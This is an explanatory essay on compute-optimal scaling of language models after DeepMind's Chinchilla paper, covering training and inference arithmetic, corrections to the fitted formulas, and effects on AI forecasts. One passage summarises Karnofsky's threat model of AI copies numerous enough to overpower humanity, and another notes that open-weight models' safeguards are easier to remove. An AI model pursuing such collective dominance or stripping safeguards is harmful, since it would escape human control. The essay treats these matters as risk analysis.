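# Smaller compute-optimal models and the cost of running many AI copies

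## What it costs to train a language model and to run one

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its developer pays to train it, and then someone pays a little more each time it runs. How these two costs compare depends mostly on the model's size and how much text it was trained on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, showed that a model a quarter the size of its predecessor could perform better for about the same training cost if it learned from more text. The smaller model was also far cheaper to run. People who worry about AI safety used simple arithmetic to draw conclusions from this about how many copies of a model could run at once, how easily models would spread or be stolen, and whether researchers outside the large laboratories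 could study them.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Each calculation is a very long series of multiplications and additions involving fixed numbers, the model's parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The large models of 2022 had tens to hundreds of billions of parameters.

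An algorithm sets these numbers during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network of connected nodes in which each connection has a strength, or "weight". When the model makes a mistake in training, the algorithm adjusts the strengths. The finished set of values is usually called "the weights". They are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware.

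Training a language model requires a measure of its mistakes, called the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model assigned the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of one in ten the loss is 2.30, and at a probability of one it is zero.

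In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing used for training. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95 whether the model was small or large, so long as data and computing did not run short. A regularity like this is called a scaling law. It is observed, not proven mathematically, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve has to flatten eventually. A developer can fit the curve to cheap small models and estimate how good an expensive one will be before paying to train it.

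Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a formula that has the flattening built in. With D for the number of tokens the model trained on,

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows, so too small a model or too little data raises the loss.

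### Two operations to run, six to train

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, because each parameter multiplies a number and the product is added to a running sum. Running a model, or inference, therefore takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues counted. This applies to the tokens in both the user's question and the answer.

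Training starts with the same calculation, the forward pass, and then works backward through the layers of the network to find out how each parameter ought to change. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide written at Google DeepMind, makes it clear why the backward pass costs twice as much. At each layer the algorithm needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in that layer's parameters, since that is what tells it how to adjust them. It also needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in the layer's inputs, because those inputs came out of the layer before, and the calculation there cannot proceed without the answer. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one. So training takes two operations per parameter going forward and four going back, six in all for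 every token, and the training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The two-to-one ratio has exceptions. The research group Epoch AI puts it at one to one for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass results back to, and at three to one in some networks that learn from small batches of examples, where updating the parameters takes a significant share of the work. Large language models have many layers and update their parameters only once every million tokens or more, so neither exception affects them much. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the simple formula's result.

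The rule also leaves out the computation a model does to compare each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is harmless for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues used. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, these comparisons take more computation than the rest of training only when the text is longer than eight times the model's internal width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a large model. Both rules also assume a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and the number of these active parameters determines how much arithmetic is needed. Finally, 6ND covers only pre-training, the long first stage on general text. Developers then refine the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come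 increasingly from this refinement and from extra computing at the time of use.

### A small model in round numbers

A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens is very close to a pairing that Hoffmann and colleagues list as compute-optimal, meaning that no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same training compute. Their formula predicts a loss of about 2.13, which corresponds to giving the right next token a geometric average probability of about 12 percent.

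Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion, or 1.2 × 10²², operations. Chips never reach their advertised speed in practice. *Transformer Math 101*, a 2023 guide from the open research group EleutherAI, suggests assuming about 120 trillion operations per second from an A100, an Nvidia chip widely used at the time. At this rate, training would take a little over three years on one A100, or 28 hours on a thousand.

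Running the model takes 20 billion operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹³ operations, which the same chip could in principle do in a sixth of a second. The computation used in training would be enough to generate 600 million such answers, or 600 billion tokens, three times the number the model trained on.

A single user would not actually get an answer in a sixth of a second. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, explains why with a formula for the time a chip needs to produce one token. In the simplest case it is the larger of two quantities:

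- the size of the weights in bytes, divided by the speed at which the chip reads its memory;
- 2N times the number of requests, divided by the speed at which the chip does arithmetic.

The chip has to read all the weights for each new token, and reading is slow. Suppose it reads two trillion bytes per second. The example model's weights take up 20 billion bytes, so reading them takes ten milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. With one user, the arithmetic circuits would sit idle more than 98 percent of the time. Providers can reduce this waste by serving many users in a batch, so that the chip reads the weights once and applies them to everyone's text. With 60 requests in the batch, reading and arithmetic take equally long, and adding more requests doesn't lower the cost per token any further. The cost of 2N operations per token is therefore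 a minimum, and a provider gets near it only with enough simultaneous demand.

The number of copies running depends on what counts as a copy. For most purposes, a copy is one running instance of the model, producing one stream of text, however many instances share a chip. By that definition, the 60 conversations in the example are 60 copies, even though they share one set of weights on one chip. But each conversation receives 100 tokens per second, far faster than anyone speaks. For comparisons with people, it is more useful to define a copy as an instance that produces text at about the speed of human thought, so a stream this fast counts as several copies.

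### How many chips it takes to hold a model

Size also determines memory. Models usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. At 32 bits it would take four, and EleutherAI reports that one can often go down to 8 bits, a single byte, without much loss of quality. Running the model adds up to about 20 percent on top. An A100 comes with up to 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which gives the following at 16 bits:

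| Parameters | Operations per token | Weights | With 20% overhead | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 20 GB | 24 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 billion | 140 GB | 168 GB | 3 |
| 280 billion | 560 billion | 560 GB | 672 GB | 9 |
| 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 30 |

These are minimums, because each conversation also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. For one 16-billion-parameter design, How To Scale Your Model calculates that this takes 512 kilobytes per token, or about a gigabyte for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. An 80 GB chip holding that model at 16 bits would have 48 GB left, enough for fewer than 50 such conversations at a time, whatever its arithmetic speed. Designers can shrink this store, but with long conversations, memory can easily be what limits the number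 of copies.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. During training, the chips must hold the weights, the proposed change to each parameter, and the running averages that a standard training algorithm keeps. By EleutherAI's figures, this takes at least 16 bytes per parameter, compared with two for the weights alone, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation. The 10-billion-parameter model, which fits comfortably on one chip when it runs, would need at least 160 GB to train.

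### Train once, run many times

A developer pays to train a model only once. After training, copying the weights costs next to nothing, and the chips are free for other work, such as running the model. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and regards it as a major advantage of AI over human intelligence, since each human worker needs separate training. It notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, whereas an instance needs only a few dozen to run. Thirty thousand chips could therefore run a thousand instances of thirty chips each, with each instance serving many conversations at once.

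Epoch AI argues that doubling the number of chips should more than double output, because the owner can train a better model as well as run twice as many copies. In its simple formula, output is proportional to the compute used to run the model, multiplied by the compute used to train it raised to some power. Epoch AI puts that power at around one, with a lot of uncertainty. If it is exactly one, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. The formula leaves out any fall in prices as output grows, and Epoch AI expects the tradeoff between training and running compute to hold only over a limited range.

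A popular model runs so often that the total cost of inference now rivals the cost of training and sometimes exceeds it, as Erdil observes.

The number of instances stood out to people thinking about catastrophic risk. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, because there could be so much of it. Karnofsky assumed that the first system able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. Whoever had the computing power to train such a system could therefore run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are guesses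 about a machine that did not exist, so the result is a guess too. But the calculation shows that the number of copies depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute. If training takes the same amount of compute and running takes a quarter as much, there are four times as many copies. More recently, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

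The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, which fits on a portable drive, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that these open-weight models cannot be recalled and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Smaller models take up less storage, and more people own hardware that can run them.

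The same qualities help researchers who want to examine a model for dangerous behavior. Many of them work outside the companies that build the leading systems, and the report finds that the companies' limited openness makes independent study harder. A smaller model costs less to run for researchers who already have the weights, though its owner is no more willing to share it. Holding a model of 280 billion parameters at 16 bits takes at least nine A100s, while one of 70 billion takes at least three.

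## The 2022 revision: similar training compute, a quarter of the size

In 2020, the best available advice for using more training compute was to build a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the best amount of training text in proportion to C^0.27. The exponents sum to one because compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

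The rule came from the observation that large models need fewer tokens than small ones to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore found that it took less compute to train a very large model and stop early than to train a smaller one until it stopped improving. They estimated that the most efficient run ends with the loss still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with training a model to within 2 percent of its eventual level, this reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large but 65 percent less compute. They suggested that "big models may be more important than big data."

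They also saw that the rule had to fail eventually, because it increased the data so slowly as models grew. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the predicted loss would be lower than a model could reach with so little text. They thought both figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

For the next two years developers spent their extra compute mostly on size. Among the large dense models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022, the amount of training text had hardly changed since GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020:

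| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, looked at 45 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022 and found that their sizes had grown slightly more slowly than the 2020 rule called for, and their training data slightly faster. Nardo also points out that a mistake in a scaling law can last, because if the law implies that training on more text isn't worthwhile, few people will run the experiment that would show it helps.

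### Finding the best size for a fixed budget

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

The easiest method to picture uses equal-compute curves. The researchers fixed nine training budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allowed, so a model twice as large got half as much text. They then plotted final loss against model size, which gave a valley-shaped curve for each budget. Models on the left side were too small to make good use of all their text, and models on the right were large but had too little training. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, the compute-optimal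 size, and then fitted a trend across the nine budgets. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51.

They also took models of fixed sizes, trained each one four times for different lengths of time, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave 0.50 for both exponents.

Finally, they fitted the formula for the loss that has one term for size and one for data. The best split follows from a little calculus. With compute fixed, making the model 1 percent larger means cutting the data by about 1 percent. At the best split, the improvement from the first change exactly cancels the damage from the second. If the two terms are A / N^α and B / D^β, that happens when

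α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Since N × D is proportional to C, the best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. The fitted values of α and β were close but not equal, and gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data.

All three methods showed that model size and training data should grow by about the same factor as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text, which keeps the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. By this standard, the large models of the time were far too big for their training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates imply that a model the size of GPT-3 would be the best choice only with about 12 times GPT-3's training compute. A trillion-parameter model would need 221 times Gopher's training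 compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules directly at a budget of 10²¹ operations. Kaplan and colleagues' rule called for a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the new rule called for about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They also repeated the equal-compute experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, where the exponents for size were 0.50 and 0.53.

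### Why the two estimates differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it on a schedule during a run so that the last steps make only fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. When they measured a model's loss after, say, 10 billion tokens, the learning rate was still high, and the loss was worse than it would have been with a schedule made for 10 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this distorted the comparison between short and long runs and contributed to the advice to favor larger models. They matched the schedule to the length of each run and showed that a schedule more than 25 percent too long clearly hurts the final result.

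The effect is real, but it turned out to explain little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then removed its possible causes one at a time, using more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before a later adjustment brought it down to 0.73. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for size changed like this:

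| Setup | Exponent for size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the other training settings, with no learning-rate decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal results into probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted computation. This makes little difference for a large model, but it omits around 90 percent of the total for the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained. During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises gradually. In the 2020 experiments, warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, which was longer than the entire best training run for many small models. The other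 settings include the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. The 2020 batch size was large and fixed, so the small models got only a few hundred updates. Fitting the learning rate schedule to the length of each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final configuration matched Hoffmann and colleagues' result with a constant learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give even more weight to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can process, out of a model's size. Their share of the total is large in tiny models and becomes negligible as models grow. Pearce and Song used the 2022 loss formula to simulate training runs at the small sizes used in 2020, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 with the embedding parameters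 left out. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting, but both support the 2022 exponents and find that the learning-rate schedule played a minor part. Most of the causes they identify are peculiar to small models, but the 2020 rule extrapolated their effects to models hundreds of times larger. Extrapolation is a risk for the 2022 rule too. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their trend at high compute budgets and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

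### Gopher against Chinchilla

The largest model in the 400 runs had 16 billion parameters, so DeepMind tested the rule at full scale. It used its own Gopher for comparison, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's training compute. DeepMind chose 70 billion, trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla.

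On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from high-school chemistry to professional law, Gopher answered 60.0 percent of the questions correctly and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. Guessing would get 25 percent, and experts were estimated to score about 90 percent. In 2021, forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent, which Chinchilla passed more than a year early. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they had in common.

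Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of texts. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the newer training setup did better than Gopher's at the same size, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably came from the setup. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which made it more likely that the text included test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on tests of plain text prediction, where they thought this problem was worst. The comparison also involved only two large models. Still, a small improvement in the training setup would hardly be enough for a model to beat one four times its size, and the result matches the prediction from the 400 smaller runs.

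Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Chinchilla, being four times smaller than Gopher, also takes less memory and costs less to run. DeepMind's researchers had already written in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, that cheaper inference would allow wider deployment. They also described several attempts to compress their trained models, none of which was very successful. Training a smaller model on more text achieved the savings that compression had not, and the model also performed better.

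### A mistake in the fitted formula

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that one of the three methods had given a wrong result. Its published formula for the loss implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods implied 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The researchers didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the 2022 paper. They worked out each model's size and training compute from the position of its dot in the image file, and its loss from the dot's color. This gave them 240 usable training runs, to which they fitted the formula again.

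Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The paper had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. More seriously, the program that searched for the best-fitting values had stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the paper's margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

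Their corrected formula is

L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 for size and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. So the correction strengthened the main 2022 result but changed the formula people had been using for calculations. Besiroglu and colleagues list several papers that relied on the faulty version, some of them from Epoch AI.

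According to the corrected formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13, so it had more parameters than it needed and far too little text. Chinchilla is almost exactly balanced, since limited size and limited data each add about 0.08. The predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference that looks tiny next to the gap in their test scores.

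Later checks have mostly been reassuring. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes listed in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15 percent from the sizes they calculated from the listed designs. Whichever sizes they used, the best ratio stayed at around 20 training tokens per parameter. It began to drift with scale only when they introduced errors that affected small and large models differently, the kind of error that had thrown off the 2020 estimate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabolas used in the equal-compute method, but the other two methods do not use parabolas and reach nearly the same exponents.

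Twenty tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. Porian and colleagues found best ratios between 11 and 22 on their two datasets. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which better text lowered the best ratio.

### Token yield

If a developer spent a model's training compute a second time, on running the model, how many tokens could it process? Dividing the 6ND operations of training by the 2N that each token takes gives

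6ND / 2N = 3D

This is the model's token yield. The number of parameters cancels out, so the yield is three times the number of training tokens. It is an upper limit because 2N is the minimum compute per token.

Gopher's yield is 3 × 300 billion, or 0.9 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's is 3 × 1.4 trillion, or 4.2 trillion, which is 4.67 times as many. For a fixed amount of training compute, the improvement would be a factor of four, because Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size. The remaining factor of about 1.17 comes from Chinchilla's larger training budget, which by the 6ND rule was 5.88 × 10²³ operations, compared with 5.04 × 10²³ for Gopher. This difference may be partly due to rounding. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 325 billion training tokens for Gopher, which would bring the two budgets within 8 percent of each other.

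A smaller model has a higher yield, even though size does not appear in the formula, because the same training budget covers more data. A developer who cuts the model to a quarter of the size can train it on four times as much text, and each token then takes a quarter as much compute to process.

The difference between the two rules grows with the budget. Since the yield is proportional to D, it grows with the same exponent. Suppose training compute rises 10,000-fold:

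| | 2020 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model size grows | about 830 times | 100 times |
| Training data grows | about 12 times | 100 times |
| Token yield grows | about 12 times | 100 times |

Under the old rule, most of the extra training compute went into a larger model. Each copy therefore needed more compute to run, and the number of copies a developer could run after training would have grown slowly. Under the new rule, that number grows with the square root of the training compute. The exact exponent makes some difference over such a long range. Hoffmann and colleagues' faulty formula would give about 145 times as many copies, and the corrected one about 90 times as many.

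Starting from the two actual models makes the contrast larger. Scaling up Gopher by the old rule gives a model with about 230 trillion parameters, 3.6 trillion training tokens and a yield of 11 trillion tokens. Scaling up Chinchilla by the new rule gives 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion training tokens and a yield of 420 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many.

But developers would have to find 140 trillion tokens of useful text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that collecting large, high-quality datasets would become much more important. Nardo used a 2022 estimate that all publicly available text came to 3.2 trillion tokens. If developers could never train on more than that, the yield would stop growing at 9.6 trillion tokens, however much compute they had. Any further compute would go into larger models, and the compute needed to run each copy would rise as fast as the budget.

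### Equal compute and equal capability

"Four times cheaper to run" compares Chinchilla with Gopher, which cost about the same to train, and Chinchilla is the better model. Someone satisfied with Gopher's performance could instead look for the cheapest model that matches it. These two comparisons are easy to confuse, and they give different numbers.

By the corrected formula, a model with about 47 billion parameters and 890 billion training tokens would have the same loss as Gopher. It would take half as much compute to train and one sixth as much to run. Alternatively, the developer can use the same training compute as Gopher to get a better model, Chinchilla, which takes a quarter as much compute to run. Chinchilla's test scores apply only to this second option, so they shouldn't be claimed for a model trained with half of Gopher's compute.

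Nardo compared PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a smaller model of equal capability. According to the 2022 formula, a model with 45 billion parameters trained on 1.75 trillion tokens would have had the same loss for 25 percent of the training compute. Nardo estimated that PaLM cost about $12 million and concluded that Google had wasted about $9 million of that.

This calculation assumes that PaLM trained on 585 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 780 billion, and its figure for PaLM's training compute, 2.53 × 10²⁴ operations, is what the 6ND rule gives for 780 billion tokens and not for 585 billion. The smaller number is exactly three quarters of the larger one. Since a token is commonly taken to be about three quarters of a word, Nardo's figure is probably a count of words. Here is the estimate again with the right number of tokens, and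 then with the corrected formula as well:

| Formula | PaLM's training tokens | Size of matching model | Its training tokens | Training compute, share of PaLM's | Running cost, share of PaLM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Nardo) | 585 billion | 45 billion | 1.75 trillion | 25% | 8% |
| 2022 | 780 billion | 55 billion | 2.2 trillion | 29% | 10% |
| Corrected, 2024 | 780 billion | 117 billion | 2.1 trillion | 58% | 22% |

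The faulty formula matters a great deal because it exaggerated how much PaLM would have gained from more text, while the wrong token count matters little. With both corrected, the matching model costs a little over half as much to train as PaLM, and the waste on a $12 million budget falls from $9 million to about $5 million. The corrections reduce the saving on inference by less. A model with 117 billion parameters would still cost less than a quarter as much to run as PaLM, and PaLM's training compute would be enough for the smaller model to process almost 11 trillion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion for PaLM.

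All of these are predictions from a curve. Nobody trained the matching model, PaLM was trained on different text from the data behind the formula, and two models with the same loss can differ on particular tasks. The matching model also minimizes only training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that a model somewhat smaller than the optimum takes little extra compute to train and is useful when inference matters. Developers later took this idea much further under the name of over-training.

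## What forecasters inferred in 2022

DeepMind published its result on March 29, 2022, and forecasters were discussing it within days. Most asked whether powerful AI would now arrive earlier or later than expected. Hardly anyone asked how many copies of a smaller model could run. The best-known estimate of the number of copies, from June 2022, did not use DeepMind's result.

### Cheaper service and an end to growth

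In an April 2022 explainer on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, the author concluded that the cost of serving text of a given quality should fall at least threefold. The author didn't know how a provider's costs were split between running models and training them, but thought the saving might make some new products worth selling.

The threefold estimate was reasonable but cautious. Under the corrected loss formula, a model with about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens would match GPT-3's loss and take less than a quarter as much compute to run. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that over-training can reduce this compute further.

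Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* later estimated roughly how OpenAI divided its compute between training models and running them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens per day, or 36 trillion per year. Training a model takes three times as much compute per token as running it, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. OpenAI was therefore using about as much compute to run its models as to train them. Cutting the compute for running them to a third would reduce the total by about a third.

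The explainer's author also concluded that language models had stopped growing and would not start again for at least a few years. By DeepMind's estimates, a model with 520 billion parameters would be worth training only with 60 times Gopher's compute. The author expected nothing larger until computing became ten times cheaper and Google also decided to spend ten times as much.

Google announced PaLM that month. It was slightly larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model in DeepMind's comparison, and used only about five times Gopher's training compute. So the forecast failed almost immediately, though PaLM is weak evidence against the reasoning behind the forecast. Nardo blamed the waste in PaLM's training on DeepMind, which had not shared its results with the team that built it, Google Brain.

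The forecast could only have applied to dense models, because Chinese researchers had already built WuDao, a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters. WuDao comes up in *Import AI 290*, the newsletter issue in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered DeepMind's paper. For Clark, the main news was that language models were about to get much better without costing more to develop. He described lower running costs as a "nice bonus", noting that smaller models are cheaper to sample from (generate text with) and to fine-tune (train further on a new dataset).

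### A forecast that moved the wrong way

The most influential forecast of the time was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. People usually call it Bio Anchors because it uses biology to guess how much computation an AI would need. According to Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, the method estimates how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone is likely to pay for that.

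The calculation starts with the computing power needed to run a human-level AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog post about the report, puts at 10¹⁶ operations per second. At about 10 operations per second for each parameter, the model would have 10¹⁵ parameters. A scaling law then gives the amount of data needed to train a model of that size, and size and data together determine the training compute. Finally, the report projects how fast computing will get cheaper, algorithms will improve and budgets will grow, to find the year when such a training run becomes affordable. Its central estimate was the early 2050s.

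Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows as N^0.8, where N is its number of parameters. DeepMind found that it should grow in proportion to N. Since Bio Anchors fixes the model's size in advance, the only effect is that the same model needs more data, costs more to train, and arrives later.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* posted the paper to the Alignment Forum on March 31 and asked what it meant for Bio Anchors. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton worked out an example in which transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones. Under the old assumption, they need 10,000 times as much data, so training takes a billion times as much compute. Under the new one, they need 100,000 times as much data and ten billion times as much compute. Hilton thought this extra factor of ten pushed the forecast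 back by a few years for anyone who trusted this part of Bio Anchors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasting, thought the overall effect should instead be that powerful AI comes sooner, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world, unless data ran short, but explained that Bio Anchors gave the opposite answer because its forecast depends on when a model will take about as much compute to run as the brain (the "sufficiently expensive model," in nostalgebraist's phrase), and it ignores how good models get before then. Kokotajlo proposed lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. Hilton replied that the finding would shorten timelines by years only if it amounted to years of progress beyond what people already expected, and doubted that it came close.

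The revision also affected Bio Anchors less than it might have, because Cotra had not used the exponent implied by Kaplan and colleagues' rule for spending compute, under which data grows only as N^0.37. With that exponent, the revision would have multiplied the training compute needed for a model 100,000 times larger by about 1,400 instead of ten. As nostalgebraist remembered later in the discussion, Cotra had considered a wide range of exponents and given substantial weight to data growing in proportion to size or faster.

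According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. A factor of ten is therefore a delay of 1.8 years at the rate Cotra expected and slightly less than a year at the actual rate.

Most of the shortfall came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent. Astral Codex Ten concludes that this was the main reason the forecast date was about twenty years too late. DeepMind's discovery was an improvement in training methods, the kind of progress Bio Anchors underestimated, but forecasters who held the model's size fixed took it as a reason to expect a delay.

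Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) departed from the model's result, raising the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent and putting the even-odds date at 2040. Cotra acknowledged that DeepMind's result meant models would need more data than expected, but other considerations outweighed this. The most important was that AI might not have to automate all of science to transform the world. Automating AI research could be enough, because much better AI would soon follow.

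### Does a human-level model have to be as big as a brain?

Readers of Cotra's update questioned whether it made sense to fix the model's size. One argued that brains are a poor guide to model size because an animal would have to live longer or have faster neurons to get more data. Evolution might therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be if animals could easily get more experience. An AI developer can collect more text, so a model much smaller than the brain might match a person.

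Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a small model with a huge training set might match a person on familiar tasks and still learn new ones much more slowly. People learn to use language from the equivalent of a few billion tokens, far fewer than any large language model is trained on, and a larger model learns more from each new piece of data. The commenter added that high-quality data is harder to get than compute, which also favors large models.

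This disagreement matters more for the number of copies than for the date. If the first commenter is right, each copy needs less compute than Bio Anchors assumes, so the same chips can run more copies. If the second is right, small models can run in great numbers but may be poor substitutes for people in any job that requires learning.

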